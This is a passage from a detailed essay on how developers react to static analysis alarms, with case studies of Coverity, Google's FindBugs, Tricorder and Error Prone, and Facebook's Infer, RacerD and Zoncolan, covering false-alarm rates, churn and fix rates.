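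Most users were less badly mistaken, but they commonly labeled an alarm false when they did not understand it. Bessey and colleagues describe a vicious circle in which users who distrust the tool label complex true errors as false, which lowers their trust further. Because true alarms can start this circle as well as false ones, the developers gave up their early belief that better technology could solve the problem of false alarms.

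Independent evidence suggests that the labels are unreliable. *Static Code Analysis to Detect Software Security Vulnerabilities* (Baca, Petersen and colleagues, 2009) reports an experiment in industry with real vulnerabilities. Average developers did not correctly identify the security warnings, and only those with specific experience did better than chance. Experience with static analysis more than doubled the number of correct answers. Sheridan estimates that a few developers learn quickly and the rest have about an even chance of reaching 50 percent accuracy after a month of supervised triage.

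There is less evidence for the circle itself. Guo and Engler, in *Linux Kernel Developer Responses to Static Analysis Bug Reports*, examined 2,125 Coverity reports on Linux from 2006 and 2007. For the two checkers with the highest false-alarm rates, developers triaged 72 percent of the reports from the first scan, but only 37 and 41 percent of those from later scans. Across all checkers, the share fell only from 63 to 59 percent. One developer told them that false alarms lower a maintainer's trust in a tool, so the maintainer overlooks later reports from it.

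This fits the first half of the circle, in which false alarms make people stop looking. Guo and Engler did not test the second half, in which distrust makes people mislabel true errors. For the checker with the third-highest false-alarm rate, triage rose from 36 to 43 percent instead of falling, though on only 42 reports. Difficulty may explain part of the pattern, because developers must read other functions before they can judge a report from the checker with the most false alarms. Engler co-founded Coverity, so the study is not independent of the company.

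### Errors that were too hard to explain

Since misunderstood alarms counted as false, Coverity dropped some checkers that worked. For many years it did not report concurrency errors, such as two threads changing the same data at once. According to Bessey and colleagues, these errors were not especially difficult to find, but they were difficult to explain to many users. A user who wants to confirm an alarm has to repeat the analyzer's reasoning by hand, so every extra step makes the alarm harder to accept and adds a chance that the analyzer made a mistake. In some respects the commercial product therefore lagged behind the research tool it came from. The company later returned to concurrency errors, and Chou's 2011 list of detectable errors includes race conditions and deadlocks.

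Analysis that removes false alarms has no such limit, because users never see it. The error reported at 5/i in the earlier example could occur only if the condition a were true at the first test and false at the second. A program called a solver can show that these conditions contradict each other, and the analyzer then drops the alarm.

Coverity combined several such filters, some for integer ranges and others for text or general logic. According to Chou, the analyzer limited computation by running them only after a faster analysis had found a possible error. The company reported that a filter based on Boolean satisfiability, a standard method for finding contradictions in logical formulas, reduced false alarms by a further 30 percent in testing.

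### Results that had to stay the same

Customers expected the same alarms from one run to the next, even after they had changed their code or installed a new version of the analyzer. Bessey and colleagues call unwanted changes in the results "churn", and they tried to keep it below 5 percent per release. This ruled out many useful techniques. They could not use random search, and they avoided time limits, because both can give different results on the same program. Losing alarms that users had already inspected was always a problem, even if the new version found many more errors.

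Stability is hard to achieve because no analyzer can follow every path through a large program. Chou and colleagues describe a shortcut that Coverity used. The analysis stops following a path when it reaches a line with facts it has already seen there, even if it has never seen them all together. Suppose one path reaches a line holding lock A, another holding lock B, and a third holding both. If the analyzer takes them in this order, it abandons the third path and misses any error that requires both locks. If it starts with the third path, it can find the error. Version 2.0 followed the true side of each branch first and version 3.0 the false side, which changed the number of errors reported by 20 percent and outraged customers.

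Some customers preferred repeatable results to better ones. The analyzer could save information about each function and use it in the next run, which gave fewer false alarms and more true ones, but customers commonly turned this feature off.

Managers had another reason to dislike change, since a falling error count made them look good. At one company, version 2.4 found about 2,400 errors, and the programmers fixed about 1,200 of them over time. After an upgrade to version 3.6, the count jumped to 3,600. The manager was furious because the upgrade seemed to have undone his team's work, and because the earlier version had missed so much. In the 2008 talk, the count after the upgrade was 2,600, so the story is better evidence of the reaction than of the numbers. Some companies never upgraded. Others refused to upgrade before a release, when knowing about more errors would have helped them most.

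Sheridan disagrees with granting such wishes and writes that "stable metrics are the enemy of quality." In his view, a company must be able to change its configuration quickly to catch real bugs and remove false alarms. His advice is about finding the most bugs, while the 5 percent cap reflects what customers would tolerate from a vendor. Neither he nor Coverity measured how many errors were missed because of the cap.

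### Freezing the old alarms

A company that had just bought the analyzer could face thousands of alarms at once. Chou gives one alarm per 1,000 lines of code as typical, so a program with a million lines would start with 1,000. Bessey and colleagues report that customers with fewer than 1,000 alarms tended to fix them all. Customers with more than that recorded the existing alarms as a "baseline", left them unfixed and fixed only new ones. Many companies arrived at this practice independently.

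Freezing the alarms in old code is sensible. The code has been running for years, so its remaining errors have probably done little harm, and any change to it might break something. New code has no such record, and the programmer who wrote it still remembers how it works. Coverity (2014) gave this last reason for recommending a "no new defects policy" along with a separate plan for the backlog. The drawback is that a frozen alarm can point to a real and serious error that nobody will look at again.

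### What developers did with the alarms

Almost all of this comes from people with a stake in Coverity. *How Do Developers Act on Static Analysis Alerts?* (Imtiaz, Murphy and Williams, 2019) provided an outside test. It covered five open-source projects that had used Coverity for at least five years, usually with less than a week between runs, and whose developers confirmed that they monitored the alarms. Four are written in C and C++, and the fifth, oVirt-engine, in Java.

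The researchers compared the alarm histories with the records of code changes. If an alarm disappeared between two runs, they counted it as fixed when developers had changed the affected file in that interval, unless the change deleted the file or merely suppressed the alarm. After cleaning the data, they had 39,495 alarms:

| Project | Alarms | Fixed | Marked false | Marked intentional | Median days to fix |
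|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linux | 17,133 | 36.7% | 4.3% | 4.6% | 245 |
| Firefox | 12,945 | 48.4% | 7.4% | 7.6% | 124 |
| Samba | 4,186 | 27.4% | 2.5% | 1.7% | 39.5 |
| Kodi | 2,325 | 49.5% | 3.6% | 13.7% | 36 |
| oVirt-engine | 2,906 | 31.3% | 44.0% | 7.0% | 96 |

The median fix rate was 36.7 percent, higher than in earlier studies of other analyzers. In one of those studies, developers fixed 13 percent of SonarQube's alarms. The 36.7 percent figure is uncertain because a change to a file may have nothing to do with the alarm. The researchers checked by hand 25 alarms per project that they could trace to a specific change, and the description of the change confirmed the fix in 91 of 125 cases.

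Developers may leave a true alarm alone because it seems unimportant, and many alarms disappeared for reasons the researchers could not determine, so a fix rate of 37 percent does not mean that 63 percent of the alarms were false. The "marked false" column does not give the share of false alarms either, because Linux developers recorded a verdict of any kind on only 15 percent of their alarms. Among the Linux alarms marked as a bug, false or intentional, 34 percent were marked false, but that figure is probably too high, since developers often fixed errors without recording a verdict. The data cannot show whether Linux met Coverity's 20 percent target.

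The Java project is the clearest challenge to the 30 percent threshold. Its developers marked 44 percent of all alarms as false, yet after almost six years they were still running the analyzer about once a day and had fixed nearly a third of what it reported. This shows that a team can keep using an analyzer with a false-alarm share well above 30 percent, at least when the analysis is free. It does not refute Bessey and colleagues, because the study included only projects that had kept using the tool and would have missed any that gave up over false alarms.

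The researchers also discarded four bursts, 31,912 alarms in total, in which alarms appeared and vanished together without any developer reviewing them. In one, a faulty Coverity update raised 3,085 alarms about a misused comma operator in Firefox, and they disappeared 13 days later. That equals almost a quarter of the Firefox alarms the researchers kept, so a vendor that aims for 5 percent churn can still far exceed it.

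Outside data suggest that developers fix alarms much more slowly than the vendor reported. Synopsys' *Coverity Scan Report Finds Open Source Software Quality Outpaces Proprietary Code* (2014) said that Linux had cut its average time to fix a newly detected error from 122 days to 6. Imtiaz and colleagues found a median of 245 days for Linux between 2012 and 2019. The two figures cover different periods and sets of alarms, but that alone hardly explains such a large gap.

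The repairs were small, typically about four changed lines in the affected file, so effort does not explain the delay. In four of the five projects, developers did not fix alarms sooner when the tool rated them more severe. Guo and Engler had already found that Linux developers marked 54 percent of reports as "unsure" when they took more than a year to triage them, compared with 17 percent of those they triaged within a year. One maintainer explained that many colleagues treat their inbox as a to-do list and forget a report once it leaves. Guo and Engler suggested running analyzers while programmers are still writing the code.

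## Google: from FindBugs to Tricorder

Google moved towards earlier warnings by trial and error. Between 2006 and 2011, a small team called BugBot tried three ways to get the company's programmers to act on alarms from one analyzer, FindBugs, and all three failed. Tricorder, which Google put into service in July 2013, runs many analyzers and shows their alarms as comments on code under review. Nearly all the published evidence comes from Google's own engineers. *Tricorder* (2015), by Sadowski, van Gogh and colleagues, describes the platform's rules and early results. *Lessons from Building Static Analysis Tools at Google* (2018), also with Caitlin Sadowski as first author, adds the history and later figures.

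### Three attempts with FindBugs

The academics William Pugh and David Hovemeyer created FindBugs, which searches compiled Java programs for patterns that tend to be bugs. In 2006, BugBot began running FindBugs nightly on Google's whole codebase and listing the alarms on a dashboard. FindBugs found hundreds of bugs, but few engineers looked at the list. Visiting a dashboard was not part of their usual work, and those who did visit had to tell new alarms from old ones.

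The team then triaged each night's new alarms by hand and filed bug reports for the most important. In May 2009, hundreds of engineers joined a company-wide "Fixit" week devoted to FindBugs. They reviewed 3,954 of its 9,473 warnings, filed bug reports on 1,746 and fixed 640, so at least 63% of the reports led to no fix. False alarms can't be the main reason, since an engineer had thought each of these warnings worth reporting. According to *Lessons from Building Static Analysis Tools at Google*, many of the bugs were real but not important enough to fix. *Using FindBugs On Production Software* (Ayewah, Pugh and colleagues, 2007) had already raised the problem of "real but trivial defects". Google's engineers also concluded that the company was too large to keep triaging alarms and filing reports by hand.

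The last attempt, BugBot, ran FindBugs whenever a programmer sent a change for review. The alarms appeared as comments in the review, where Tricorder would later show them too. Programmers could suppress false alarms and hide low-confidence ones. BugBot was meant to show only new alarms but sometimes showed old ones as new, and at Google's scale its results could arrive late or out of date.

Google dropped the system in 2011, when it replaced its review tool. Programmers had lost confidence in the system because of false and unwanted alarms, and with personal filters, two people could see different alarms on the same code. Showing alarms during review was therefore not enough to make people use them. In 2014, only 35 developers at Google ran FindBugs from the command line, 20 of them just once.

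### Whose opinion decides what is false

Some of the unwanted alarms were correct, so Google counts an alarm as an effective false positive if the developer takes no corrective action, whether or not the alarm is correct. For example, one Google analyzer warns when Java code calls `contains` on a hash table, because the method searches the table's values and programmers often mean to search its keys. If a programmer did mean to search the values, the warning is wrong, but it is not an effective false positive if she responds by switching to the clearer name `containsValue`. A correct alarm is an effective false positive if the developer misunderstands it or thinks it too trivial to fix.

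Engineers filed bug reports on 44 percent of the warnings they reviewed during the Fixit. If filing a report does not count as a corrective action, 84 percent of the reviewed warnings were effective false positives. The term "effective false positive" therefore covers both wrong analysis and unimportant bugs. More precise analysis of the kind Airbus needed would have solved only the first problem.

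### Checks that stop the build

While BugBot was struggling, the team working on Clang, a C++ compiler, succeeded with another method. The team wrote a new check, ran it over the entire codebase and fixed every existing violation automatically. It then made any new violation a compiler error rather than a warning, because it had found that Google's developers ignored warnings.

Google's Java developers copied this approach in a tool called Error Prone. Its first check looked for calls like this one:

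```java
checkNotNull("uid was null", uid);   // should be (uid, "uid was null")
```

The function should stop the program if its first argument is null. The programmer has swapped the arguments, so the function tests a fixed piece of text, which is never null, and the test always passes. Before turning on a check for this kind of mistake, the team generates a fix for every instance in the codebase and sends each project the fixes for its own code. Once the owners have approved all the fixes, the team makes the mistake a compiler error. Of the developers surveyed after receiving these fixes, 57 percent were happy to get them, 41 percent were neutral and 2 percent responded negatively.

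A check that stops the build must produce no effective false positives, because a false alarm would stop a programmer from building correct code. Airbus pursued the same goal by making its analysis more precise. Google's engineers instead pick patterns simple enough to recognize with certainty and leave other errors to other tools.

Simple checks can still find serious errors. This line of Java mixes a 64-bit number `f` into a hash, a number that summarizes an object:

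```java
result = 31 * result + (int) (f ^ (f >>> 32));
```

The expression `f >>> 32` moves the upper half of `f` into the lower half, and `^` combines the two. If someone later changes `f` to a 32-bit number, the code still compiles, but in Java shifting a 32-bit number by 32 places leaves it unchanged. The program then combines `f` with itself, which always gives 0, so `f` no longer affects the hash. An analyzer only needs to know the type of `f` to catch this. Google fixed 31 instances when it turned on the check.

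The team also surveyed developers about how serious such errors were. Those who had met an error while compiling considered 74 percent of the cases real problems, compared with 21 percent for those who had received a fix for the same kind of error in finished code. (Sadowski and colleagues had earlier reported a smaller gap, of about two to one.) The team attributes the difference in its survey to a "survivor effect", since tests and reviews have already caught the errors that matter most by the time code is finished. The comparison therefore suggests that early alarms are more often about errors worth fixing. It does not show that people take the same error more seriously when they see it sooner.

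### Comments during code review

Many serious errors are too hard to detect with certainty or to repair automatically across the codebase. Google reports these through Tricorder, under looser standards:

| | Check that stops the build | Comment during review |
|---|---|---|
| Effective false positives | none | under 10 percent |
| Subject | correctness only | also style and readability |
| Fix | mechanical if possible | clear, but may take thought |
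| Speed | adds less than 5 percent to compile time | results within 5 to 10 minutes |

Some false alarms are tolerable in code review because authors expect imperfect comments and can decline a suggestion. Review also leaves time for slower analysis, since the average review of a change longer than one line takes over an hour. Reviewers can see when an author has ignored an alarm, which adds some social pressure. Programmers are also more receptive to comments on style at this stage. A compiler error about unreachable code, by contrast, would only annoy someone who has temporarily disabled part of a program to test the rest. After review and testing, developers hesitate to reopen their code. Facebook's engineers also single out review as the time to report alarms.

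By default, Tricorder shows most alarms only on lines that the change touched, for much the same reasons that Coverity's customers froze their old alarms. Google makes a few exceptions. For example, if a programmer deletes the only code that used a variable, Tricorder still reports the variable as unused, even though the line that declares it is unchanged.

Early in Tricorder's development, users could hide individual analyzers or choose how confident an alarm had to be before it appeared. The team removed these settings and immediately got complaints about annoying alarms. As Google recounts in a later book chapter, the team asked users what annoyed them and found faults in the analyzers that the settings had hidden from the people who could fix them. The C++ style checker was also running on Objective-C files and producing useless results, so the team fixed it. The HTML checker was wrong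 so often that people who wrote HTML usually hid it, so the team switched it off.

Teams can still choose additional analyzers for a whole project. One warns when a change to a data format would make stored data unreadable, which is useful only to teams that store data in that format. Project-wide settings also prevent colleagues from working against each other. Without them, one programmer might remove unused imports while another, who has hidden the warning, keeps adding them.

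Tricorder's analyzers can attach a suggested fix, which the code's author can preview and apply with a click. In 2014, developers previewed Error Prone's fixes far more often than they applied them. Sadowski and colleagues suspect that many used the preview as an explanation of the alarm and then made the change in their own editor.

By January 2018, Tricorder had 146 analyzers, 125 of them from outside the team that ran it, so that team needed a way to deal with bad ones. Under the 2015 rules, an analyzer went on probation when its "not-useful rate" reached 10 percent, and its author had to show progress. Above 25 percent, the team could turn it off immediately, though they usually worked with the author to fix the analyzer. *Lessons from Building Static Analysis Tools at Google* describes a stricter rule, under which the team disables any analyzer above 10 percent until its author improves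 it, though permanent removals were rare.

One example is an analyzer for Java documentation comments, which started on probation while its developer worked to bring the rate below 10 percent. In week 24 of 2014, a bug in the analyzer made the rate jump. Clicks revealed the problem quickly, and the developer traced the bug through click records and users' reports. But the developer didn't release the repair until week 33, so users had to put up with the bug for about two months.

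### How the not-useful rate works

Google measures the annoyance an analyzer causes by counting clicks. Anyone in a review can click "Not useful" on an alarm. The reviewer can click "Please fix" to ask the author for a repair, and the author can click "Apply fix" if the analyzer has suggested one. Sadowski and colleagues define

not-useful rate = NOT USEFUL / (NOT USEFUL + PLEASE FIX + APPLY FIX)

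"Tricorder: Building a Program Analysis Ecosystem" reports daily averages of 48 not-useful and 716 please-fix clicks but gives no average for apply-fix clicks. Not-useful clicks are about 6 percent of the two reported types combined, or 48/(48 + 716). Adding about 200 apply-fix clicks a day would lower that share to 5 percent, the typical figure the paper gives for late 2014. By January 2018, there were 250 not-useful, 5,000 please-fix and 3,000 apply-fix clicks a day, so the not-useful share was 250/8,250, or about 3 percent. Google's book chapter puts the overall rate of effective false positives at "just below 5%". Leaving out the apply-fix clicks from the 2018 figures gives a similar rate, 4.8 percent.

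But the rate does not measure effective false positives as Google defines them. In 2015, Tricorder produced about 93,000 findings a day, and developers clicked "Not useful" or "Please fix" on fewer than 800 of them. Most of the others were on unchanged lines, so Tricorder did not display them, and Google could not measure how many findings developers saw. An alarm that a developer sees and ignores is an effective false positive, but the formula does not count it. It also does not count alarms that developers fix without clicking anything.

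These clicks are consistent with a wide range of effective false positive rates. Suppose Tricorder displayed 10,000 (an invented number) of the 93,000 findings. The rate would be about 0.5 percent if developers fixed everything except the 48 findings they called not useful, but about 93 percent if they acted only on the 716 that reviewers asked them to fix.

Sadowski and colleagues acknowledge that clicks are an imperfect measure. Many developers fix a problem before the reviewer sees it or use their own editor, which makes the rate too high. Others ignore alarms they don't intend to fix, which makes it too low. Sadowski and colleagues still call clicks a good signal for "developer annoyance", and the documentation analyzer supports this more modest claim.

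The overall rate also mostly reflects opinions about style. A collection of more than 35 style checkers produced about 79,000 of the 93,000 daily findings, and style checkers received 416 of the 716 please-fix clicks. Error Prone's checks in Tricorder, which look for likely bugs, produced only about 80 findings a day. A low rate for the whole platform is therefore weak evidence of how people would react to a tool that reported only subtle errors.

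### Where the 10 percent came from

Google applies the 10 percent limit to two measurements. Before Google adds an analyzer to Tricorder, the analyzer's developers run it on existing code and check a sample of the alarms by hand. Developers should feel that at least 90 percent of the alarms point to a real issue. After launch, Google applies the limit to clicks.

*Lessons from Building Static Analysis Tools at Google* explains in a footnote that the first author, Sadowski, initially chose the 10 percent limit "somewhat arbitrarily". The footnote adds that 10 percent seems to be a sweet spot for developer satisfaction and matches the cutoff at other companies. But neither account of Tricorder compares developers' reactions under different limits, so Google's experience shows that people will use a platform run under this rule, not that they would have abandoned it at 15 or 20 percent.

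The claim about other companies is weak too. In 2015, Sadowski and colleagues wrote that their threshold matched the one used by platforms "such as Coverity". They cite a press release in which Coverity reported that its own product had a false-positive rate of 9.7 percent in open-source projects, but there is no cutoff in the press release. Coverity's developers wrote that they aimed for less than 20 percent, in an article that Sadowski and colleagues cite elsewhere in the paper. The two targets are also hard to compare, because Coverity's was for alarms that were wrong and Google's is for alarms that developers don't want.

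Later authors have repeated the limit without this history. *Adaptive and AI-Augmented Security Testing* (2026), a survey, presents it as a required maximum "false positive rate" for every analyzer in production, which makes it sound like a measured share of wrong alarms. The survey also says Tricorder processes hundreds of thousands of code changes a day, while Google's engineers reported about 50,000 in 2018.

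### Complaints that stopped when the message changed

In 2014, the Error Prone team added a check for a text-formatting function in Guava, Google's library for Java. Formatting functions usually accept several kinds of placeholder, such as `%s` for text and `%d` for whole numbers, and replace each with a value. This one accepts only `%s`. A programmer who wrote `"%d files"` and supplied one number got an alarm about too many arguments, because `%d` did not count as a placeholder. The alarm looked wrong to her because she saw one placeholder and one number.

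About once a week, someone clicked "Not useful" and filed a bug report, claiming that the check had miscounted, but the check was right every time. The reports stopped after the team changed the message to state that the function accepts only `%s`. For another analyzer, Sadowski and colleagues found that 75 percent of the bug reports came from misread messages, and better wording or a link to documentation resolved them.

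Coverity's users had also called alarms false when they didn't understand them, and Coverity dropped some checkers as a result. Google's experience shows that a better message can sometimes save a check. The formatting error was an easy case because one sentence explains it completely. An error that depends on the timing of two threads would need a much longer explanation, so rewording might not have saved the checkers that Coverity dropped.

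Explanations also caused trouble for AutoCommenter, a Google tool that uses a language model to point out departures from the company's coding guidelines. *AI-Assisted Assessment of Coding Practices in Modern Code Review* (2024) reports a study of about 370 of its comments that developers had rated, 54 percent of them as useful. Fifteen raters from other teams judged the same comments and found 60 percent useful, so the developers were not much harsher than outsiders. Both figures were well below the 80 percent that Google wanted before a wider launch. Even when the code did break a guideline, raters often could not see the connection from the tool's short summary. The team then rewrote the summaries for the guidelines that the tool cited most often.

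### The system in 2025 and 2026

In Critique, Google's code review system, 370 tools had each posted at least 100 findings by 2026. Ziftci, Greene and colleagues (2026) report in *LLM-Based Automated Diagnosis Of Integration Test Failures At Google* that many of these tools are still fixed checks of style, tests and similar matters that use no AI. The 10 percent limit remains a general guideline. In the paper's formula, clicks on a "Helpful" button replace apply-fix clicks.

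Most findings still get no response. The median feedback rate is 0.0012, or about one click per 830 findings. The mean is much higher, at 0.10, so a few tools must get most of the clicks.

Ziftci and colleagues built one of the 370 tools, Auto-Diagnose, which uses a language model to explain why a test failed. It is not a static analyzer, but Google judges it by the same clicks. Since its launch in May 2025, it has run 224,782 times and received 517 clicks. Of these, 436 were "Please fix", 51 were "Helpful" and 30 (5.8 percent) were "Not helpful".

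That rate depends heavily on the reviewers. Only they can click "Please fix", which asks the author to use the diagnosis. Authors, who have to deal with the failed test, can click only "Helpful" or "Not helpful", and 30 of their 81 clicks, or 37 percent, were negative. Yet Auto-Diagnose ranked 14th of the 370 tools on the share of authors' clicks that were positive, so for most tools in Critique, at least 37 percent of authors' clicks are negative. A tool can stay below the 10 percent limit even when many of the authors who respond are dissatisfied, if enough reviewers click "Please fix".

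Authors' clicks probably make the tool look worse than it is, because people are more likely to report a bad experience than a good one. Three experts examined 71 of its diagnoses and judged 64 correct. The other seven failed because log files were missing. Missing logs also led the tool to post about 20 comments saying only that it needed more information, and one of the 11 developers interviewed brought this up. Ziftci and colleagues conclude that developers are especially sensitive to unhelpful comments that appear in their work without their asking.

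## Facebook: Infer, RacerD and Zoncolan

Facebook ran one analyzer in two ways, first as a nightly list of alarms and then as comments on code under review, and developers reacted very differently. The analyzer, Infer, came to Facebook in 2013, when the company bought Monoidics, a startup that had built it from academic research on proving programs correct. Facebook first used it on its phone apps. The company can repair its website within hours, but a faulty app stays on a phone until the owner installs an update. *Moving Fast with Software Verification* (Calcagno, Distefano and colleagues) reports that many of the recorded Android errors came from null pointers or from running out of memory, so the team began by checking for null pointer errors and for resources that a program acquires but never releases.

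*Scaling Static Analyses at Facebook* (2019) describes Infer's first deployment as a failure. Each night, Infer analyzed the whole Android codebase and produced a list of alarms. The team went through the list by hand and assigned 20 to 30 alarms to the developers who seemed best able to fix them. Those developers acted on almost none. The team had worked hard to reduce false alarms and believed that fewer than 20 percent of Infer's alarms were false, which was also Coverity's target.

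The team then had Infer comment on code changes during review, much as Google did with Tricorder. The fix rate rose to over 70 percent, although the team said that neither the analysis nor its share of false alarms had changed. Peter O'Hearn, one of the engineers, calls this "a stark lesson" and dates it to 2014 in the slides for a later talk (O'Hearn (2023), in *Underapproximate Reasoning at Scale*). When Facebook released Infer as open-source software in 2015, it reported a recent fix rate of around 80 percent. If developers changed their code only for true alarms, at most about 20 percent of the alarms were false, which fits the team's belief.

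### Why developers ignored the nightly list

The result surprised the analysis experts but not Facebook's developers, who offered two explanations. One was the effort of switching context. A developer who receives an alarm while working on a different problem has to stop, recall how the other code works, and later return to the original problem. During review, the author is already thinking about the code and expects comments on it. The alarm still has to come quickly, because a comment that takes an hour or more may arrive after the discussion has ended.

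The other explanation was relevance. It is hard to tell who should deal with an error somewhere in a large codebase. The person who caused it may have left the company, and someone who knows the code may have no reason to work on it now. An alarm about a change goes to the person making the change, who is usually the right person to deal with it.

Both explanations are plausible, but the comparison does not test them. The small number of alarms matters less. The true fix rate for nightly alarms could have been 10 percent instead of zero, but not 70 percent. If developers had been as willing to fix the nightly alarms as the later ones, the chance of their fixing two or fewer out of 20 would have been below one in a million. This assumes the alarms were independent, which they may not have been if a few developers received most of them.

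More importantly, the team changed several things at once and did not assign alarms at random. The nightly list covered the whole codebase, including code that had run for years, while the review comments covered errors that a change had just introduced. Errors in old code tend to matter less because of the survivor effect that Google's engineers described. To fix one, a developer must also prepare, test and submit a separate change, whereas during review the change is already open. Review also adds social pressure, as at Google.

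Coverity's customers often froze old alarms while fixing new ones from the same tool, which suggests that the age of the code matters by itself. Batch reports can lead to many more fixes than Facebook's did, at least among developers who have chosen to monitor them. In each of the five projects that Imtiaz and colleagues studied, developers fixed more than a quarter of the alarms from periodic Coverity runs.

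A cleaner experiment would use only alarms about new code, showing a random half during review and the rest the next day. Facebook's engineers report no such experiment. Their result is good evidence for sending alarms about new code to its author during review, but it doesn't show how much of the gain came from the timing.

Later authors have generalized the result. *Hippodrome* (2021), a paper on repairing concurrency errors, cites Facebook and Google for the claim that developers are about 70 percent likely to fix a bug reported at compile time, compared with 0 to 21 percent for one reported after they have submitted the code. Facebook's 70 percent came from code review, not compilation. The 21 percent appears to come from Google's survey, where developers considered that share of errors real problems. It was not the share they tried to fix.

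### Analyzing a change in minutes

A tool must run quickly to comment on code during review, but Infer takes over an hour to analyze some of Facebook's apps from scratch. Examining each function alone saves time but misses errors that span several functions. In 2017, the team looked at fixes for null-pointer errors, data races and security errors, and found that more than half involved more than one function.

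Infer handles this with procedure summaries. It analyzes each function once and records what the function needs in order to run safely and what holds after it returns. When another function calls it, Infer uses the summary and does not go through the code again. These two lines from OpenSSL, a widely used encryption library, show why that helps:

```c
revtm = X509_gmtime_adj(NULL, 0);
i = revtm->length + 1;
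```

The function on the first line can return null, which makes the second line fail. The null originates several calls further down, and the full error trace has 61 steps. But the summary of `X509_gmtime_adj` lists null as a possible result, so Infer only has to combine that fact with the second line. The team reported this error and 14 others to OpenSSL, whose developers fixed them all.

Summaries also save work when code changes, because those of unaffected functions remain valid. In 2015, according to Calcagno and colleagues, Infer analyzed the full codebase every night, which could take more than four hours, and stored the summaries. The nightly run had failed as a source of alarms, but its summaries were useful for code review. When a developer submitted a change, Infer reanalyzed only the functions that the change modified and those that depended on them. The aim was to comment within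 ten minutes on average. By 2019 the target was 15 to 20 minutes, including the time to fetch and build the code.

Infer also has to recognize old alarms so that it does not show developers errors they did not introduce. It analyzes the code before and after the change and by default reports only new alarms. It matches alarms using a fingerprint computed from the type of error and the parts of the message that do not depend on the error's position. Line numbers would be unreliable because adding one line at the top of a file shifts all the others. The method can fail when a developer renames a class or variable, because an old alarm may then look new.

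### RacerD: from proof to useful alarms

A data race occurs when two threads access the same memory at the same time and at least one of them writes to it. The result can depend on which thread is faster, so the error may appear once in a thousand runs and be hard to reproduce. In early 2016, a team at Facebook began building a tool to prove that programs have no data races, and expected the first version to take about two years.

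Late that year, the engineers of Facebook's Android app asked for help moving part of the News Feed, the app's main screen, from one thread to several. Hundreds of classes written for a single thread would have to work with many. *RacerD* (Blackshear, Gorogiannis and colleagues, 2018) describes how the team gave up on proof and agreed on a simpler tool. It had to report races that developers would want to fix, follow calls across classes, and finish checking a change within 15 minutes. It also had to work without annotations stating which lock protects which data, because adding them to thousands of lines would have taken too many people.

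The resulting tool, RacerD, does not try out the orders in which two threads can run. For two threads of 40 instructions each, a computer checking a billion orders per second would need more than 3.4 million years. RacerD instead summarizes how each method uses memory, as in this simplified example:

```java
class Counter {
    int count;
    synchronized void reset() { count = 0; }
    int read() { return count; }
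}
```

The word `synchronized` makes `reset` hold a lock while it runs. The summary of `reset` records a write to `count` with a lock, and the summary of `read` records a read of `count` without one. A lock protects `count` only if both methods use it, so RacerD reports a race. It reports nothing if it can determine that both methods always run on the same thread.

To keep false alarms rare, RacerD compares only memory accesses that are written the same way in the source code. It misses a race if two threads reach the same memory under different names. Two Facebook engineers tried to close such gaps with additional analyses, but both attempts produced too many false alarms to deploy.

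RacerD is therefore not sound, and for a time nobody could explain in theory why it worked well. Gorogiannis, O'Hearn and Sergey partly explained it in *A True Positives Theorem for a Static Race Detector* (2018). They proved that an idealized version, RacerDX, reports only real races, assuming that no function calls itself and that the program chooses at random at every branch and loop, so that any path through the code can run.

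The second assumption can cause false alarms because real programs do not choose between branches at random. Suppose that a flag determines which of two threads may use some data, as in the Airbus program that AstréeA could not prove correct. RacerD treats both branches as possible at any time, so it reports a race that the flag prevents. The Android engineers had told the team that most of their code used plain locks and hardly ever relied on such conditions, so the assumption causes few false alarms there.

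The theorem does not hold for RacerD itself. RacerDX raised 10 to 57 percent fewer alarms on the Java projects that Gorogiannis and colleagues tested, and Facebook kept using RacerD. The theorem still influenced RacerD's design. Its developers later added a rule that if only one thread can reach an object, only that thread can reach anything inside it. The rule can hide real races, but it removes false alarms and is usually right.

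### A fix rate of 50 percent

Developers fixed about half of RacerD's alarms before submitting the change, compared with over 70 percent for Infer's earlier analysis. Blackshear and colleagues argue that many of the unfixed alarms were true, because a developer may postpone a fix to a later change, or the cause may lie in another team's code. As a benchmark, they use a check for values that a C++ program stores and never reads. In theory this check raises no false alarms, yet developers fixed only 70 percent of what it reported. Subtracting the other 30 percent from the half of RacerD's alarms that developers left unfixed, they guess that about 20 percent of RacerD's alarms were false.

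The subtraction is slightly wrong. If developers fix 70 percent of true alarms and no false ones, and s is the false-alarm share, then

0.7 × (1 − s) = 0.5

which gives s = 29 percent. Blackshear and colleagues expect that developers postpone more fixes for races than for unused values, which would bring the figure down again. With a fix rate of 60 percent for true alarms, it would be 17 percent. They also looked at samples of ignored alarms and got the same impression of around 20 percent, but they consider the real share unknowable. Even after hours of work, the author and the reviewer sometimes could not tell whether a race was possible.

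A resolved alarm is not always a bug. Developers resolved more than 2,500 of RacerD's alarms, either by changing how the program behaved or by adding an annotation that documented which thread a method runs on. Each kind of fix accounted for hundreds of alarms or more. The annotations can be useful, but where developers only added one, the code may already have been correct.

Facebook's developers valued the alarms despite the lower fix rate, because races are hard to find by other means. The move to several threads succeeded and made scrolling more than 5 percent faster. Benjamin Jaeger, an Android engineer, said the project "would not have been tenable" without Infer, which includes RacerD. The team learned of only three races that RacerD had missed in production, all because of bugs in the tool. Someone reported a fourth, but RacerD had warned about it and the developer had misunderstood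 the message.

Coverity had left out concurrency errors for years because users did not understand them. Facebook's team worked hard to explain them. Each RacerD alarm shows the chain of calls leading to each of the two accesses and which access holds a lock. At first, RacerD sometimes raised tens of alarms on a single line, so the team limited it to one alarm per access and one per pair of methods. The Android engineers had also asked for these alarms and needed them to finish a project, whereas Coverity's salespeople showed alarms to strangers.

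### Zoncolan: different readers for different alarms

Facebook built Zoncolan to find security and privacy errors in its web code, more than 100 million lines written in Hack, the company's variant of the language PHP. It follows data from a source that an attacker can control to a place where the data could do damage. Facebook's *Zoncolan* (2019) gives the example of a form for adding someone to a group. The program built the form's address by appending a username to a fixed beginning:

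```php
$url = "https://facebook.com/groups/add_member/" . $username;
```

An attacker could supply `../../users/delete_user/` as the username. The `../../` moves two levels up the path, so the form would be sent to a different address and delete the user's account. Zoncolan reports that outside input reaches the form's address and lists each step in between. It can check the entire codebase in under 30 minutes.

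Two groups of people read these alarms. Most authors of code changes are not security experts, and a doubtful alarm would cost them a lot of time. Security engineers can judge doubtful alarms, but there are few of them. Facebook therefore sends an alarm to one of three places, depending on how reliable its category has proved to be. The shares are for more than 1,100 issues in 2018 that were serious enough to need immediate action:

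| Reader | Alarms | Usual time | Share of serious issues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Author of the change | clearest categories | during review | 46% |
| Security engineer on call | less certain categories | before the change goes in | 33% |
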